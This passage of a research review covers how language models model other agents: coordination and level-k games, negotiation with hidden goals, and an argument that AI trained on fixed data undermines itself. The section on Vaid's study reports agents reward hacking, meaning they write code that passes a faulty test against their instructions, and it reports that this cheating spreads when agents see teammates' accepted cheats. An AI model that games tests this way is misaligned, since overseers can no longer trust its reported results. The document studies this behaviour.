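The researchers tested 14 models in 1,260 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the expected word nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the other models succeeded in 20% to 30% of games, compared with about 6% for two players choosing at random. The most common mistake was for the player who knew more to ignore what the other didn't know. When neither player knew, most models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games if the prompt told them to think about the other's knowledge, and almost never if it didn't. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without this instruction.

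Most of the other models were small, with at most 31 billion parameters, and each model played only ten games per combination of prompt and condition. The results therefore show a clear difference between small models and one large one, but provide little evidence about how leading models compare.

### How many levels deep

Researchers have also measured language models' depth of reasoning, as level-k models define it. The classic games are a poor test because language models have probably read about them and because different levels can lead to the same action. For example, when two players divide a pile of items, a level-1 player claims whatever a level-0 player leaves, so a level-2 player claims exactly what the level-0 player claimed.

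Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed games that avoid this overlap. In one, each player names a number from 50 to 70 and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 24 if it is exactly two below the other player's number, or 8 if it is exactly one below. A level-0 player names 70, a level-1 player 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10. In another game, the right choices run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on, so a model can't succeed by continuing a simple pattern.

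One study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models kept to the right depth fairly accurately up to level 10, whereas people rarely go beyond level 2. The models' mistakes usually came from counting the wrong number of steps rather than miscalculating a best response. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves, which included some random variation, and it fell more in some games than in others.

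Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that older models did not adjust during play. In one game, four players each decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player. People tend to give about half at first and less over the ten rounds. Qwen 2.5 models of various sizes kept their contributions flat or raised them. Larger models reasoned more deeply, but each model kept to one level of reasoning throughout.

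Teo also cites an experiment in which leading models guessed about 18 in games where players try to guess two thirds of the average, or similar games. The best guess in Nagel's classroom was about 25, so a player who reasons further than its opponents can guess too low and lose.

### Partners with hidden goals

Most of these tests hide what a partner knows or how deeply it reasons, but not what it wants. However, half of Juneja and colleagues' tasks give each agent a private goal in addition to the shared one. On the standard tasks, models succeeded in about 15% of attempts with private goals and 22% without. On the hard tasks, the rate was about 5% in both cases. Some agents announced their private goal immediately, which let their partners block it, and others pursued it at the expense of the shared task. The questions at the end were only about what partners knew, so the scores don't show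 whether a model had worked out what its partner wanted.

*Mind or Message?* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers probe what a model believes about its partner during a negotiation and compare it with the facts hidden from the model. They also list every deal that can't be improved for one side without harming the other, which lets them connect a poor deal to a specific mistake about the partner. Human negotiators often assume that the other side's interests oppose their own, even on issues where the two agree. They can then miss gains, like two players in matching pennies who both want the coins to match but don't know it.

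### When agents copy each other

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, published in November 2026, Vaid studied how agents that work together change each other's behaviour. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, including a faulty one that required a wrong answer. The agent could report the faulty test, submit correct code that failed it, or cheat by writing code that passed it, which its instructions forbade. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

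When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted, which marked code as accepted if it had passed the tests. Among agents running the same model, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

An accepted cheat shows an agent how to cheat and suggests that cheating is allowed, and both seem to matter. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone do it. Without that statement, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. But 34% of agents also cheated after seeing a cheat, even though an AI reviewer had rejected it in almost every case.

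The other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. How much agents cheated also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, while on another none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

These results show why testing agents one at a time can mislead. A lone agent never sees a history that includes a teammate's cheating, but in a team such histories can quickly become common. If each of 16 agents independently had a 7% chance of cheating, there would be a 69% chance that at least one did, and the others could see its code in the next round.

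An evaluator could show a lone agent an invented record, and Vaid used planted records in many of the experiments, but the record has to resemble what the agents would produce themselves. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. An evaluator who wrote the examples by hand would therefore have greatly underestimated how often agents copy one another's cheats.

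The timing of a response also matters. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

### Does AI built for a fixed world undermine itself?

Trivedi and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond testing. Developers train AI systems on fixed data and frozen models of human preferences, then measure them on benchmarks that don't respond. They call this approach "solipsistic", and describe its consequences with three definitions:

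- *Endogenous non-stationarity* is the dependence of transition probabilities or rewards on a policy π to which other agents adapt.
- The *train-test-deploy gap* is J_train(π) − J_deploy(π). J_train is the expected discounted reward if the world keeps behaving as it did in the historical data, and J_deploy is the expected discounted reward once others have adapted.
- A policy with adjustable parameters θ is *self-undermining* if the change in θ that raises J_train fastest lowers J_deploy. In symbols, ∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0.

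In the matching pennies example, the co-player has shown heads 70% of the time. Let θ be the probability that the matcher shows heads. If the co-player never changed, the matcher would win a share 0.3 + 0.4θ of the rounds, so training on the record pushes θ towards 1. But suppose the co-player adapts, showing heads with probability 1.2 − θ whenever θ is at least 0.5. The matcher then wins only 2.4θ − 2θ² − 0.2 of the rounds.

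| θ | Wins expected from the record | Wins after the co-player adapts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 54% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 44% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 20% |

Above 0.6, further training makes the matcher's real results worse. This depends on how strongly the co-player responds. If it responded only a fifth as much, training would keep improving the matcher's results until it always showed heads, when it would still win 60% of rounds.

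Trivedi and colleagues prove that a policy is self-undermining if it meets several conditions. The other agents must best respond to it, their responses must change smoothly, and the policy must exploit a pattern that lasts only while they don't adapt. Their adaptation must also harm the agent using the policy, and be strong enough for the harm to outweigh the gain. The proof is sound but short, because the conclusion follows almost directly from the conditions, and it doesn't show how often they hold. Adaptation can also help an agent, as when a naive learner learns to cooperate with a LOLA agent.

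The paper reports no new experiments but cites many cases of people, institutions and programs adapting to deployed systems, such as pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices above the competitive level. These cases show that endogenous non-stationarity occurs, but they are weaker evidence that systems undermine themselves, since the pricing algorithms gain at their customers' expense.

The main conclusion, that a superintelligence developed this way is unlikely to be cooperative, is therefore argued rather than demonstrated. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. They add that even a system that could predict everyone's responses should not impose an outcome, because people in an open society must be able to contest decisions that affect them. This claim is about legitimacy, so measuring a system's abilities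 could not settle it.

A defender of scaling would answer that other agents' adaptation can be predicted like anything else. For example, a matcher that knew how its co-player responds would set θ at 0.6 and win 52% of the time. Trivedi and colleagues reply that if scale were enough, failures among other agents should diminish as systems become more capable. Failures did diminish in two of the 2026 tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually found the right word where smaller models failed, and GPT-5 overtook people at creating beliefs. But the other players in these tests were copies of the same model or passive characters, and none learned to exploit the model's policy.

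Trivedi and colleagues also argue that modelling an opponent's model of oneself leads to a regress that has to stop somewhere. They cite Nachbar, but his theorem doesn't show that learning fails. They point out that decades of better modelling have not made financial markets predictable over the long term. That is to be expected when good predictors compete, just as two equally good players of matching pennies each win half the time. Such competition limits what a trader can earn from prediction, but doesn't make better prediction harmful.

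Their point about data is harder to answer, because no system's training data can include the world's response to that system. A defender has to assume that responses to earlier systems, and general knowledge of how people behave, are a good enough guide. Vaid's results show that this assumption can fail even among copies of a single model, since the way the agents behaved when alone gave little warning of what they would do in teams. However, Vaid discovered this simply by letting the agents see each other's work. Trivedi and colleagues propose going further, with evaluations in which the other participants adapt to the policy being tested. Running such evaluations on increasingly capable models would show whether the train-test-deploy gap grows or shrinks with capability.
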